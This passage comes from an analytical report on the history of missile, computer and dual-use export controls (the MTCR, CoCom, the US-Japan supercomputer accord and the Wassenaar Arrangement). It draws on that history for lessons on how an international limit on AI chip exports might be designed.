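| Category I | Rockets, cruise missiles and drones above the threshold; their stages, engines and guidance sets | Strong presumption of denial, whatever the purpose |
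| Production facilities for Category I | A plant for building such missiles or their stages | No exports |
| Category II | Propellants, gyroscopes, special steels, test equipment; systems that reach 300 km with a smaller payload | Case-by-case review |

The presumption against Category I exports applies to space launchers as well as weapons. Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, a government may approve such an export only on "rare occasions". The buyer's government must first give binding assurances about how it will use the item and promise not to copy it or pass it on without consent. The exporting government is then responsible for ensuring that the item is used only for its stated purpose.

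Production facilities are the only goods that members have agreed not to export at all, though the Guidelines add "until further notice". A government that buys a factory can supply itself and others, instead of having to return to the seller for more missiles. The founders meant to leave a determined buyer with a slow route. Speier explained that the buyer would have to assemble missiles from small parts, which is difficult.

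Most licence applications concern Category II, which includes many goods with civilian uses. Officials weigh the risk that weapons of mass destruction will spread, the aims of the buyer's missile and space programmes, how important the item is to those programmes, the buyer's assurances, any relevant treaties, and the risk that terrorists will get the item. In 1992 the members extended the regime beyond nuclear weapons to chemical and biological ones, which can weigh much less than 500 kilograms. The strong presumption of denial now also applies to any missile or listed part, however small, that the exporting government believes a buyer intends to use to deliver any of these weapons. Since 2003 members have also had to maintain "catch-all" controls, under which an exporter may need a licence even for an unlisted item if it could end up in a programme to build missiles for delivering these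 weapons.

Members tell each other which export licences they have refused, and the no-undercut rule builds on these notices. According to the MTCR itself, a member must consult the others before selling what one of them has refused, but may then go ahead. Karako describes the rule more strictly, as a promise to refuse whatever another member has refused. The notices provide something that cooperation needed in the last section's two-supplier game, because a member can find out that an order it refused is back on the market. But they don't show whether another member has quietly filled the order without consulting anyone.

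The regime has no secretariat. The French foreign ministry distributes documents and hosts regular meetings in Paris. The members normally hold a plenary once a year, alongside meetings of technical, licensing and intelligence experts. All members must agree to every decision, including those on new items and new members. The regime has no inspections, and if one member doubts that another is following the Guidelines, the two discuss it between themselves.

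The Guidelines leave each export decision to "the sole and sovereign judgement" of the government that makes it, so a company that breaks the rules answers only to national law. The United States goes further than the others and also punishes foreign companies. One that knowingly supplies listed parts to certain missile programmes can lose access to American missile-related exports and US government contracts for two years. This law is not part of the regime, but it has probably done more than any of the regime's meetings in Paris to make outsiders take the rules seriously.

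The regime's members have never promised to limit their own missiles. South Korea, for example, joined in 2001, and in 2012 the United States agreed that South Korea could extend the range of its ballistic missiles to 800 kilometres. The regime serves only the first of the two aims that an agreement on AI chips could have, which is to deny a capability to others.

### Russia inside, China outside

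The founders soon admitted most of Western Europe, Australia and New Zealand. Argentina followed in 1993, Russia, Brazil and South Africa in 1995, Turkey in 1997, Ukraine in 1998 and South Korea in 2001. Only India has joined since 2004. The MTCR's *Membership* page says that members consider a candidate's commitment to non-proliferation and whether its export control system works. Membership gives no right to buy anything, and members are supposed to be as careful in trading with each other as with outsiders. Other governments can apply the Guidelines on their own, and the regime formally recognises four that do: Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia.

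The regime admits members by consensus, so a single member can block an applicant. India announced in 2005 that it would adhere to the Guidelines, and the United States backed its membership from 2010, but Italy blocked the application in October 2015. Observers linked the veto to an unrelated dispute over two Italian marines whom India accused of killing fishermen. India joined in June 2016 after what NTI calls a "deal" with Italy. By then it already had nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, so its entry brought a potential supplier into the regime but came too late to prevent an Indian missile programme.

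Russia's membership has become the greater difficulty. Russia held the chair when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reported in 2026 that Russia uses its position in this and two similar regimes to veto new items on their control lists. The missile regime still functions, and governments inside and outside it base their national lists on the Annex. A member can also add items to its own list without waiting for the others, but the common list will not include new items that Russia opposes.

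China has not joined the regime, but it agreed in 1992 to adhere to the Guidelines. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* records that the US government found in 1991 and again in 1993 that Chinese transfers of M-11 missile parts to Pakistan had violated the Guidelines. The transfers broke Chinese pledges and American laws but did not violate any treaty.

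In August 1993 Washington imposed sanctions over the M-11 parts, and a year later it negotiated the removal of those sanctions. China promised to export no ground-to-ground missiles above the threshold. It also accepted the American view that a missile's inherent capability counts, whatever range and payload the seller advertises. The State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994) points out that the promise was stricter than the regime because it was a ban rather than a presumption of denial. The promise was also narrower, since it covered only complete missiles. The two governments left parts and technology, the subject of the sanctions, for later talks. Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements* (2000) reprints China's further pledge, made in November 2000, not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that can deliver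 nuclear weapons.

China applied for membership in the 2000s, but the application stalled because members still had doubts about Chinese exports. SIPRI says China then lost interest. China's most precise commitment had come from a bargain with one government that could lift sanctions in return. The regime contributed the threshold and definitions that the two sides argued about.

### Did it stop missile programmes?

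Supporters and critics of the regime agree that it once did some good. Its standards are "widely regarded as effective", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). Karako, who wants to scrap its central rule for close allies, credits it with raising the cost of missile programmes, slowing them and helping to end a few, naming Iraq, South Africa and Brazil. Neither source shows how much of this would have happened without the regime. The four best-known cases, which include Argentina, all have other explanations as well.

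The Condor II is the strongest example. In the 1980s Argentina, Egypt and Iraq worked on this missile, which was meant to carry about 500 kilograms some 1,000 kilometres. Argentina led the development, Iraqi money helped pay for it, and companies from West Germany, Italy and other European countries supplied much of the technology. The project was vulnerable to the regime's controls because most of its essential suppliers were in founding countries. After 1987 the United States pressed those governments to stop their companies from supplying the project, and supplies became harder to obtain. Egypt withdrew, and Argentina cancelled the missile in the early 1990s.

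But Argentina had also suffered hyperinflation in 1989. Its new president, Carlos Menem, wanted good relations with Washington, and Iraq was no longer a possible partner after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The regime made the missile slower and more expensive to build, which must have made it easier to give up, but the case doesn't prove that Argentina would have finished it without the regime. European companies had also been able to help for years while their governments negotiated common controls.

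In Brazil, arms companies planned ballistic missiles for export, with Iraq among the likely customers. The companies had trouble getting foreign technology, but they also ran out of money around 1990, when Iraqi orders stopped. South Africa built a long-range rocket, reportedly with Israeli help, and gave it up in the early 1990s. By then it had dismantled its nuclear weapons, its war in Angola was over and apartheid was ending. American pressure helped end the rocket program, but South Africa had already lost its main reason for having the rocket.

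Iraq is the weakest of Karako's examples. Before 1991 its engineers had roughly doubled the range of Soviet-supplied Scuds by fitting lighter warheads and adding fuel, the same trade-off that the Annex warns about. The programme ended because Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN then banned Iraqi missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and inspectors supervised their destruction. Export controls had made some parts harder to find but had not stopped Iraq from firing the modified Scuds at Israel and Saudi Arabia.

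Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all joined the regime after abandoning their missiles, so a simple comparison of members with non-members would make it look more effective than it was. Its effect could also be underestimated, because outsiders can't count the programmes that governments chose not to start after a licence refusal, and members keep their refusals confidential.

Delay is easier to observe. In the early 1990s, American sanctions and pressure led Russia to drop its plan to teach India how to make an upper-stage rocket engine that burns liquid hydrogen, although Russia still sold India finished engines. India did not fly a successful upper stage of its own design until 2014. The delay lasted many years, but the technology is of little use for weapons, because liquid hydrogen has to stay extremely cold and an army cannot keep a missile fuelled with it. India continued developing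 its military missiles, which used other fuels.

North Korea and Iran are the regime's clearest failures. North Korea obtained Scuds from Egypt around 1980, before the regime existed, and learned to copy them. It sold missiles to Iran during the Iran-Iraq war, and Iran later built a large missile industry of its own. Both countries have since supplied missiles or drones to Russia, a member of the regime, for the war in Ukraine. As Karako puts it, "the game may be up" when former targets of the controls become suppliers. The Guidelines don't restrict what members import, so a member could technically buy from Iran without breaking them.

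Large suppliers outside the regime weakened it from the start. In 1988, a year after the founders announced it, China sold Saudi Arabia several dozen missiles with a range of 3,000 kilometres. Other countries developed what they could not buy. Pranay Vaddi and Ola Craft, who both served on the US National Security Council, point out in CSIS's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies* that South Korea and Taiwan built sophisticated missiles in spite of the regime. They also note that nine states have nuclear weapons, the same number as in 1987. In that time South Africa gave up its weapons and North Korea acquired some, but the regime caused neither change.

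The pattern across these cases is fairly consistent, though each case is open to argument. The controls had the most effect when a programme depended on companies in member countries and its government had other reasons to stop. They at best delayed programmes whose governments had a willing supplier outside the regime, or enough engineers and time.

### Drones and the American reinterpretations

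The founders wrote their rules for missiles, but the Annex also covers drones, including those built only for reconnaissance. The American MQ-9 Reaper can carry well over a tonne and fly much further than 300 kilometres, so it falls into Category I. A request for one faced the same strong presumption of denial as a request for a ballistic missile. The Guidelines exclude manned aircraft, even those that can deliver a nuclear bomb, such as the F-16 fighter.

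From 2017 the United States asked the other members to relax the rules for drones. Its proposal of March 2018 would have moved drones below a certain top speed into Category II, without changing the treatment of cruise missiles or production facilities. American officials revised the text several times to meet objections but did not obtain consensus. On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would act alone and treat selected Category I drones as Category II if they could not exceed 800 kilometres an hour. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) reports that the decision followed years of lobbying by American arms manufacturers. President Biden kept the policy, but Karako thinks it achieved little because the State Department attached conditions that slowed each request.

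On 3 January 2025, Biden issued a memorandum that made it easier to approve, case by case, exports of some Category I missiles and space launchers, as well as drones, to partners with strong export controls. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025) lists the aims as strengthening allies, strengthening the American defence industry and supporting cooperation under AUKUS, the security pact with Australia and the United Kingdom. Crowell & Moring's *Biden Administration Updates Policy Guidance* (2025) notes that the memorandum still ruled out exports of complete production facilities.

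The second Trump administration went furthest in loosening the rules on drone exports. On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review export requests for drones much as it reviews those for manned fighter aircraft. The requests no longer face the strong presumption of denial, and officials decide each one under the general American policy on arms sales. The change cleared the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reaper drones, according to Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025).

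On each of these occasions, the United States relied on the national discretion that the Guidelines give every member, without leaving the regime or seeking an exemption. Washington had been unable to change the common text without consensus, but it could still reinterpret the text on its own.

The main argument for the changes is that refusing to sell drones had created competitors. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* reports that an American official told Reuters the United States would lead the drone market under the new policy instead of leaving it to Turkey and China. The Washington Institute (2025) argues that a strict American reading of the rules let China, Turkey and others take over markets in the Middle East and Africa. Karako adds that the industries of Israel and South Korea also grew while the United States held back. He stresses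 that China sells drones without the restrictions on use that the United States imposes, so refusing to sell may have left the world with more drones and less control over them. When Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine was flying Turkish Bayraktars and no comparable American drones.

That example reflects American policy more than the regime. Turkey and South Korea are members themselves, and Israel follows the Guidelines informally. The Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms, well short of Category I, so Turkey could export it without any presumption of denial. American companies could have sold drones of that size under the same rules. The argument is stronger for large drones and for China, which agreed in 1992 to follow the Guidelines but, according to press reports and outside experts, has exported Category I models. Demand and cheap electronics would probably have produced several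 drone industries anyway, but American refusals gave them customers sooner.

Vaddi and Craft make a different case for the January 2025 memorandum. They argue that an ally with good conventional missiles has less reason to build nuclear weapons, so selling missiles can now help limit the spread of nuclear weapons, which was the founders' reason for restricting sales. Strict rules also led friendly countries to seek help elsewhere, as when South Korea turned to Russia for help with its space launcher. Vaddi and Craft consider the memorandum consistent with the Guidelines because the assurances and safeguards remain.

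Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official who worked on missile controls for decades, is the most detailed critic of the relaxation. In *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*, he objects that the memorandum apparently ends the American practice of refusing all Category I exports to non-members. The United States may now support some non-members' space launchers while still refusing to support their military missiles. The regime had always treated the two alike, and separating them makes it harder to object when Iran describes a rocket as a space launcher. He also expects American companies to suffer, because the new exports will help foreign rivals develop their own products.

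His objection about precedent is the most important for the regime. In 2018 he warned that an exception for drones could later justify one for missiles with conventional warheads, which armies were increasingly using. The January 2025 memorandum did extend to missiles, and Karako now proposes a presumption of approval for close allies, along with help building factories. Two RAND reports from 2014 and 2018 played down the danger that buyers would turn drones into cruise missiles, so the drone exception may do limited harm in itself. Van Diepen worries more about how other suppliers will use the same freedom. A member such as Russia could approve missile technology exports to its own partners, describe them as support for a space programme, and cite the American decisions if Washington objected.

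## How were computer exports controlled before AI?

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies withheld military technology from the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom. Its lists covered computers, software, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery. CoCom was stricter than the missile regime because a member generally needed the consent of all the others to sell a listed item to the Soviet Union. In 1991 the United States and Japan added a separate arrangement for supercomputers, the closest precedent for controls on AI chips.

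### A committee without a treaty

CoCom began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. It eventually had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. It kept three lists, for nuclear items, munitions, and industrial goods with military uses. According to *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989), the industrial list included goods designed for making weapons, goods containing know-how that would help make weapons, and goods that the Soviet bloc lacked and was unlikely to produce.

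A government that wanted to license the sale of a listed item had to ask the committee for an exception, which any member could block by objecting. Governments could decide alone only on items in the less sensitive half of the industrial list. This veto was stricter than the missile regime's no-undercut rule, which requires only consultation.

CoCom was not based on a treaty. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) explains that it remained a "gentlemen's agreement" because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet-bloc trade. The committee in Paris did not penalize members that ignored its decisions, and each government chose which sales to submit to it.

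A case from 1976 shows how CoCom's controls could go wrong. The Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then changed its mind because such presses were available from France, and asked CoCom for an exception. French exporters had sold the machines without CoCom's approval, but France never admitted to the sales, so CoCom rejected the American request and the company lost the order.

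The committee had a staff of about a dozen and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. It left enforcement to national licensing officials, customs officers and police, whose numbers varied widely. In the late 1980s Norway had six officials for export licensing, while the responsible office in the US Commerce Department had 488, by Wrubel's count. Importing governments certified that goods had arrived and would not be re-exported without permission, but buyers could still divert goods through neutral countries such as Austria, Sweden and Switzerland.

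### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation was looking for machine tools that could cut quieter submarine propellers. John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, had revealed that the Americans could track Soviet submarines by their noise. The organisation used a small Japanese trading firm to reach Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba, which agreed in 1981 to supply four milling machines. The machines cost $17.4 million, stood two storeys high and could shape propellers nine metres across, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*. Kongsberg Trade, part of a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, provided the computers that guided them.

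CoCom banned the sale of milling machines with more than two axes, the directions of movement that the computer controls. The machines that Toshiba Machine sold to the Soviet Union had nine. The company told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model to a civilian electricity company in Leningrad, and no official noticed that a different machine was leaving the country. Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to check the machines. The company sold four more, with five axes, in 1984. An investigation that Toshiba later commissioned found that Toshiba Machine's top management had authorised the sales, The Christian Science Monitor reported.

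According to the Japanese account, the trading firm's disgruntled Moscow manager threatened to reveal the sales unless someone paid him and, when nobody did, wrote to CoCom in December 1985. Pentagon officials maintained that they had pieced the case together from other clues. The public learned of it from a Detroit newspaper in April 1987.

The criminal penalties were light. Japan's three-year limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had expired, so the Tokyo District Court could convict Toshiba Machine and two executives only for later supplying parts and software. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports suspended prison sentences and a fine of 2 million yen (about $15,700), less than a thousandth of the price of the first four machines. The Japanese government also barred the company from exporting to the Soviet bloc for a year. Norway closed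 Kongsberg Trade and charged its manager with giving false information to the licensing authorities.

The United States had more leverage, because Toshiba sold billions of dollars of goods there. An executive order excluded Toshiba, Kongsberg and the two subsidiaries from US government contracts for three years, with some exceptions, and banned imports from the subsidiaries. *Multilateral export control violations*, a provision added to American law in 1988, put foreign firms at continuing risk of such sanctions, which would last two to five years. American law was the strongest deterrent, as it was with the missile regime.

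Japan then raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five, extended the time limit for prosecution to five years, and planned to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway proposed extending its time limit for prosecution from two years to ten and hiring about 50 per cent more licensing staff. These reforms addressed a basic weakness of CoCom. Some members lacked the staff to check their companies' shipments against the lists that all members shared.

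The harm done by the sale is less clear. A Pentagon official estimated that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion on anti-submarine warfare to make up for it. But the Los Angeles Times reported that American authorities later contradicted each other about whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the machines arrived.

Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had also sold the Soviet Union milling machines with Kongsberg controls, 140 of them over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Toshiba had previously turned the Soviet buyers down, but it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment, just as a supplier in the two-country game sells once it believes the other will.

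### Did CoCom work?

Lind and Mastanduno draw three discouraging lessons from CoCom for today's American controls on China. One is that control lists grow until they become hard to enforce. A longer list gives officials more licences to review and puts more of the allies' trade at risk. Lind and Mastanduno find that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when the embargo was narrow. In 1976 the Bucy Report, a Pentagon study, recommended controlling manufacturing know-how, which both civilian and military factories use. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States pressed its partners to restrict even personal computers in common commercial use. Presidents also used controls to punish Soviet conduct, and members of Congress attacked sales that seemed to help the Soviet army.

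The history only partly supports this lesson. CoCom members already requested thousands of exceptions a year during the détente of the 1970s, before much of the American push for broader lists. Governments that felt less threatened wanted to trade more, which probably weakened discipline at least as much as the long lists did.

The Soviet Union obtained key technology despite export controls. By the early 1980s, according to Lind and Mastanduno, about 1,000 KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director attributed about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands to intelligence operations, some of which used open sources. The Pentagon estimated that these efforts cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. In Lind and Mastanduno's view, the Soviet Union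 was held back mainly by its own economy. Factory managers had to meet production quotas and had little reason to risk new methods. Chinese companies are much better at absorbing foreign technology and improving on it.

The third lesson is that controls divide allies. When Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions and extended them to European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to fulfil the contracts. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." The allies fell out even though the Warsaw Pact accounted for at most 10 per cent of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

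CoCom's decisions applied to all members at once, an advantage over the recent controls on chipmaking equipment, which let buyers stockpile from countries that were slower to act. Lind and Mastanduno still advise against reviving CoCom because allies would have to choose openly between the United States and China.

CoCom's record looks better if its purpose was to keep a lead over the Soviet Union rather than to cut it off from Western technology entirely. President Reagan described it that way in 1987, saying that CoCom protected the West's "qualitative technology edge" (Reagan Library, 1987). Philip Hanson, whose study of Soviet technology imports Lind and Mastanduno call authoritative, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics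 contributed to a lead of two to five years.

Mountain was judging his own programme, and neither man could fully separate the embargo's effects from the failings of the Soviet economy. But the Pentagon's figures suggest that a lead of 4–6 years remained even after a decade of successful theft. If computers become 50 per cent faster each year, machines that far behind are 5–11 times slower. The theft also used up Soviet money and skilled labour, and copying kept engineers working on designs that the West had already moved past. CoCom probably helped prolong the lead, though nobody can say by how many years.

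### The supercomputer arrangement

A country that has nuclear test data can use a supercomputer to help design nuclear weapons with fewer tests. In the early 1990s, the United States and Japan were the only serious producers of supercomputers, so either could have undercut the other's export restrictions. In June 1991, the two governments concluded talks on common restrictions, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Supercomputer Export Curbs Planned*.

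They defined a supercomputer as any machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second (Mtops). The White House announced that they would consult each other before every sale to a country of concern, such as one that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and would require strict safeguards against misuse. They also hoped that European countries whose companies were starting to make such machines would join the arrangement.

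The Wisconsin Project's *Pentagon Urges Reduction in Controls on Supercomputers* explains that buyers in countries such as India, Israel and Pakistan needed an export licence and had to accept a security plan for the supercomputer. The plan could require guards, records of who used the machine and for what, and access for inspectors. The suppliers were therefore trying to control how buyers used the computers as well as who received them.

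This partnership made sense only while Japan was a competitor. In the mid-1990s, the US State Department suggested ending the accord unless Japan agreed to raise the threshold, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers*, an opinion piece against the change. If the threshold rose high enough, only American companies would have had machines above it to sell, and the department doubted the accord would then be worth keeping. The case for the US controlling AI chip exports alone today rests on the same reasoning.

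### How fast the thresholds rose

*Computers* (1994), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, soon raised the speed limit from 195 to 1,500 Mtops by agreement with Japan. The rule also explains the measure, which adjusts each processor's speed for the length of the numbers it handles, as TPP does, and then combines the results for all the processors in a machine.

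In 1996 the United States divided the world into four tiers for computer exports, much as the AI Diffusion Rule later used three. Exporters needed licences to ship computers above a set speed to the third tier, which included China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. The later values in the table come from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The sources include testimony published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2000) and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). The table omits two further increases in the speed threshold, in 1999 and early 2000.

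| Date | Threshold in Mtops | What it governed |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | New definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 260 | Licences for any computer sold to China |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | Licences for most exports; civilian buyers in the third tier had a higher limit |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Licences for the third tier |
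| January 2001 | 85,000 | Licences for the third tier |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Licences for the third tier |

GAO counted seven revisions to the performance threshold for computer export controls in eight years, which raised it nearly a thousandfold from 195 Mtops (millions of theoretical operations per second). For sales to China, the comparable threshold rose about 730-fold, from 260 to 190,000 Mtops, doubling every ten months on average. The pace was uneven, with a nearly sevenfold rise in the last 17 months.

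Ordinary processors improved more slowly than the threshold rose. They became roughly 50 per cent faster each year in this period, or about 25 times faster over eight years. The remaining thirtyfold increase came about because the government based the 2002 threshold on servers that held 32 Intel processors. A control that had once caught a fast single processor therefore now exempted a machine with 32 much faster ones.

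Some increase in the threshold was unavoidable. Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). That was four to eight times the speed that defined a supercomputer under the 1994 rule. If the threshold had not changed, officials would have spent their time on licences for ordinary office computers.

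But the thresholds rose faster than the market required. To justify the increase to 190,000 Mtops, the government told Congress that ten companies would offer the new servers by early 2002. When GAO contacted them, only one, Unisys, was making such a machine. The old threshold was also restricting little trade, since exporters applied for only 16 licences at or above 85,000 Mtops in 2001 and received 15. An earlier GAO audit, *Export Controls* (1998), also found that the 1996 relaxation relied on a Stanford University study that lacked evidence for its claim that the computers were uncontrollable.

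The government's better argument was that buyers could link slower machines into a cluster. The State Department thought clustering made the controls futile, but an October 2001 Pentagon analysis found that clusters could not match a single powerful computer. GAO's position shifted. In 2000 it found that clustering had made the controls ineffective, according to a later GAO document, but its 2002 report stressed how much manual work a cluster needed without the manufacturer's software.

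Inspections also fell behind. According to the Acronym Institute, rules from 1998 required American officials to check every computer above 2,000 Mtops after its delivery to a third-tier country. China's government decided when the inspectors could come, and by January 2002 the inspectors still had more than 700 checks to do.

In December 2005 the members of CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, replaced Mtops with adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second). The measure counts only calculations with numbers of at least 64 bits. It gives each operation a weight of 0.9 on a vector processor, which handles many numbers at once, and 0.3 on an ordinary processor. The United States set its threshold at 0.75 weighted teraflops in 2006, so a machine with ordinary processors could reach 2.5 trillion operations per second before it needed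 a licence. The measure suited scientific computing, but AI chips mostly calculate with much shorter numbers.

### What this means for a limit on AI chips

A fixed TPP limit would become outdated in the same way. A single H200 would score roughly 500 million Mtops under the old formula, which counts a 16-bit operation as half of a 64-bit one. That is about 2,600 times the 2002 threshold. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, already exceeds the American threshold for AI chips, a TPP of 4,800, and Nvidia released a slower version for China in December 2023.

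An agreement would therefore need a quick way to change its thresholds. Seven revisions in eight years would be very hard to achieve if national parliaments had to approve each one. Consensus can also be slow. When the United States moved to 190,000 Mtops without waiting for its Wassenaar partners, their threshold was still 28,000.

How the limit should change depends on the agreement's purpose. If the purpose is to keep a rival behind, members could raise the limit as the best chips on the market improve, as long as the gap between the two stayed wide enough. This is more practical now than in the 1990s, when ordinary processors were on sale everywhere, because only a few foundries can make advanced AI chips.

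A moving limit is much worse at keeping a dangerous capability out of reach. In 2001 the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 Mtops or more would significantly help China's weapon designers. These computers did not become less useful when faster ones came on the market, yet the export threshold soon rose to 19 times that level. For AI, the limit might even have to fall over time, because better algorithms can get the same results with less computing power.

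Either kind of agreement would also have to deal with clusters. In 2002 it was hard to make many computers work as one, but AI developers now routinely do so with thousands of chips. If an agreement limited only the performance of each chip, a buyer could make up for slower chips by using more of them, though this would take more electricity and equipment. The AI Diffusion Rule's country limits were one answer to this problem.

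## Why has the Wassenaar Arrangement not taken up AI chips?

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary regime in which 42 states keep common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. It succeeded CoCom in 1996, and its lists cover many kinds of computers and chips. It has no common rule on AI chips, though it seems a natural place for one because the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are all members. Russia is also a member and can block any change to the lists. But the United States also had its own reasons to act elsewhere, and listing the chips would have done less than the American rules do.

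### How Russia became a founding member

CoCom's members dissolved it in March 1994, after the Soviet bloc collapsed. They could build its successor from two unfinished projects, according to CSIS's *Notes on Creating an Export Control Regime*, in which James Lewis draws on his experience of creating such regimes. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council had been negotiating privately about sales of conventional arms, and the G7 had been working on dual-use goods that might help terrorists. The new arrangement combined the two, which is why it has one list for weapons and another for dual-use goods. Negotiators reached agreement in December 1995 in Wassenaar, a Dutch town near The Hague, and 33 states adopted the founding document, the Initial Elements, in July 1996.

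Russia's admission was part of a wider American effort to bring the former Soviet bloc into a cooperative order. In a later article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, Lewis recalls that Russia was suspicious of the West but willing to try. Russia was also admitted because it was one of the world's largest arms exporters and, outside the group, could have taken the orders that members refused. In June 1995 Russia promised to sign no new arms contracts with Iran, and in return the United States agreed to support it as a founding member.

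Because the Wassenaar Arrangement included Russia, CoCom's former target, it could hardly name a new target. Its members also disagreed about the old controls, which the Europeans hoped to shrink and the Americans hoped to preserve, according to Lewis. The Initial Elements therefore state that the arrangement is not directed against any state or group of states. Its declared purpose is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and related technology, although the founders were thinking mainly of Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea.

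American export rules for AI chips depend on where the chip is going and where the buyer has its headquarters. A Wassenaar entry only describes an item, and each government decides which destinations are dangerous. Members could therefore add AI chips to the list and still approve every sale to China.

### What the members owe each other

The members meet once a year in Vienna, usually in December, under a rotating chair. Groups of technical experts and licensing officials prepare the decisions. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that to join, a state must have a serious export control system and follow the main non-proliferation agreements. The munitions list has 22 headings. The dual-use list has nine categories, from special materials to aerospace, and marks some items as sensitive or very sensitive.

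Members write both lists into their national law, but each government alone decides whether to grant a licence. If it refuses a sensitive dual-use item to a buyer outside the group, it tells the other members within 60 days. For less sensitive items it sends a summary twice a year. CoCom worked very differently:

| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The Soviet bloc and other communist states | None named |
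| Sale of a listed item to a target or outsider | Generally needed the consent of all members | The exporting government decides |
| What other members learn | The proposed sale, before approval | Refusals, after the decision |
| Sale that another member opposes | Any member could block it | Allowed; if another member refused the same sale in the past three years, the seller reports it within 60 days |
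| Change to the lists | Consensus | Consensus |

The founders thus gave up the veto over sales but kept the one over rules. The arrangement is also weaker than the missile regime, whose members must consult before selling something another member has refused to sell. Under Wassenaar's rules, supplier B in the two-supplier game described earlier could take the order that A turned down and inform A two months later without breaking any promise. Listing AI chips would have made such a sale visible to the other governments but would not have prevented it.

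### Which chips and computers are on the list?

The most detailed public evidence is the dual-use list itself. Most chip entries in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (December 2022) describe specialised military or scientific needs. They cover chips that work in extreme heat or cold, very fast converters between analogue and digital signals, and large programmable chips whose circuits the user can rearrange. The list also covers custom chips of unknown function if they have more than 1,500 terminals or run faster than 3 gigahertz.

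Two entries on the Wassenaar control list appear to cover AI chips. One lists "neural network integrated circuits", with no performance threshold. The other lists neural computers, which it defines as devices that imitate neurons in hardware by changing the strength and number of connections between their parts. Nvidia's H200 does not do this, because it is a general processor that multiplies numbers, and the neural network exists only in the software. The United States had the first entry in its own control list for years but still had to write a new one in October 2022 to control Nvidia's chips.

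The Wassenaar list still rates computers by adjusted peak performance, a 2005 measure based on 64-bit calculations. Exporting a general-purpose computer requires a licence if it exceeds 70 weighted teraflops, almost a hundred times the American threshold of 2006. A processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers scores zero, however fast it is with the shorter numbers that AI uses.

Under this measure, a buyer can need a licence for an older AI server but not for a newer one that is much faster at AI work. Nvidia's H200 chip can perform about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second. It gets the weight for ordinary processors, 0.3, so it scores about 20, far below the limit. A server with eight H200s would score about 160 and need a licence, if the eight count as one machine because they share memory. Nvidia's newer B300 is more than twice as fast as the H200 at AI work, but the company cut its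 64-bit speed to little more than one trillion operations per second, so a server with eight B300s scores about 3.

Clusters also escape the controls, because the rules for calculating the score exclude computers joined by a network. A data centre with thousands of servers therefore counts as thousands of separate machines. The list covers some equipment for linking computers at more than 2 gigabytes per second, but it exempts the controllers that connect a computer to an ordinary network.

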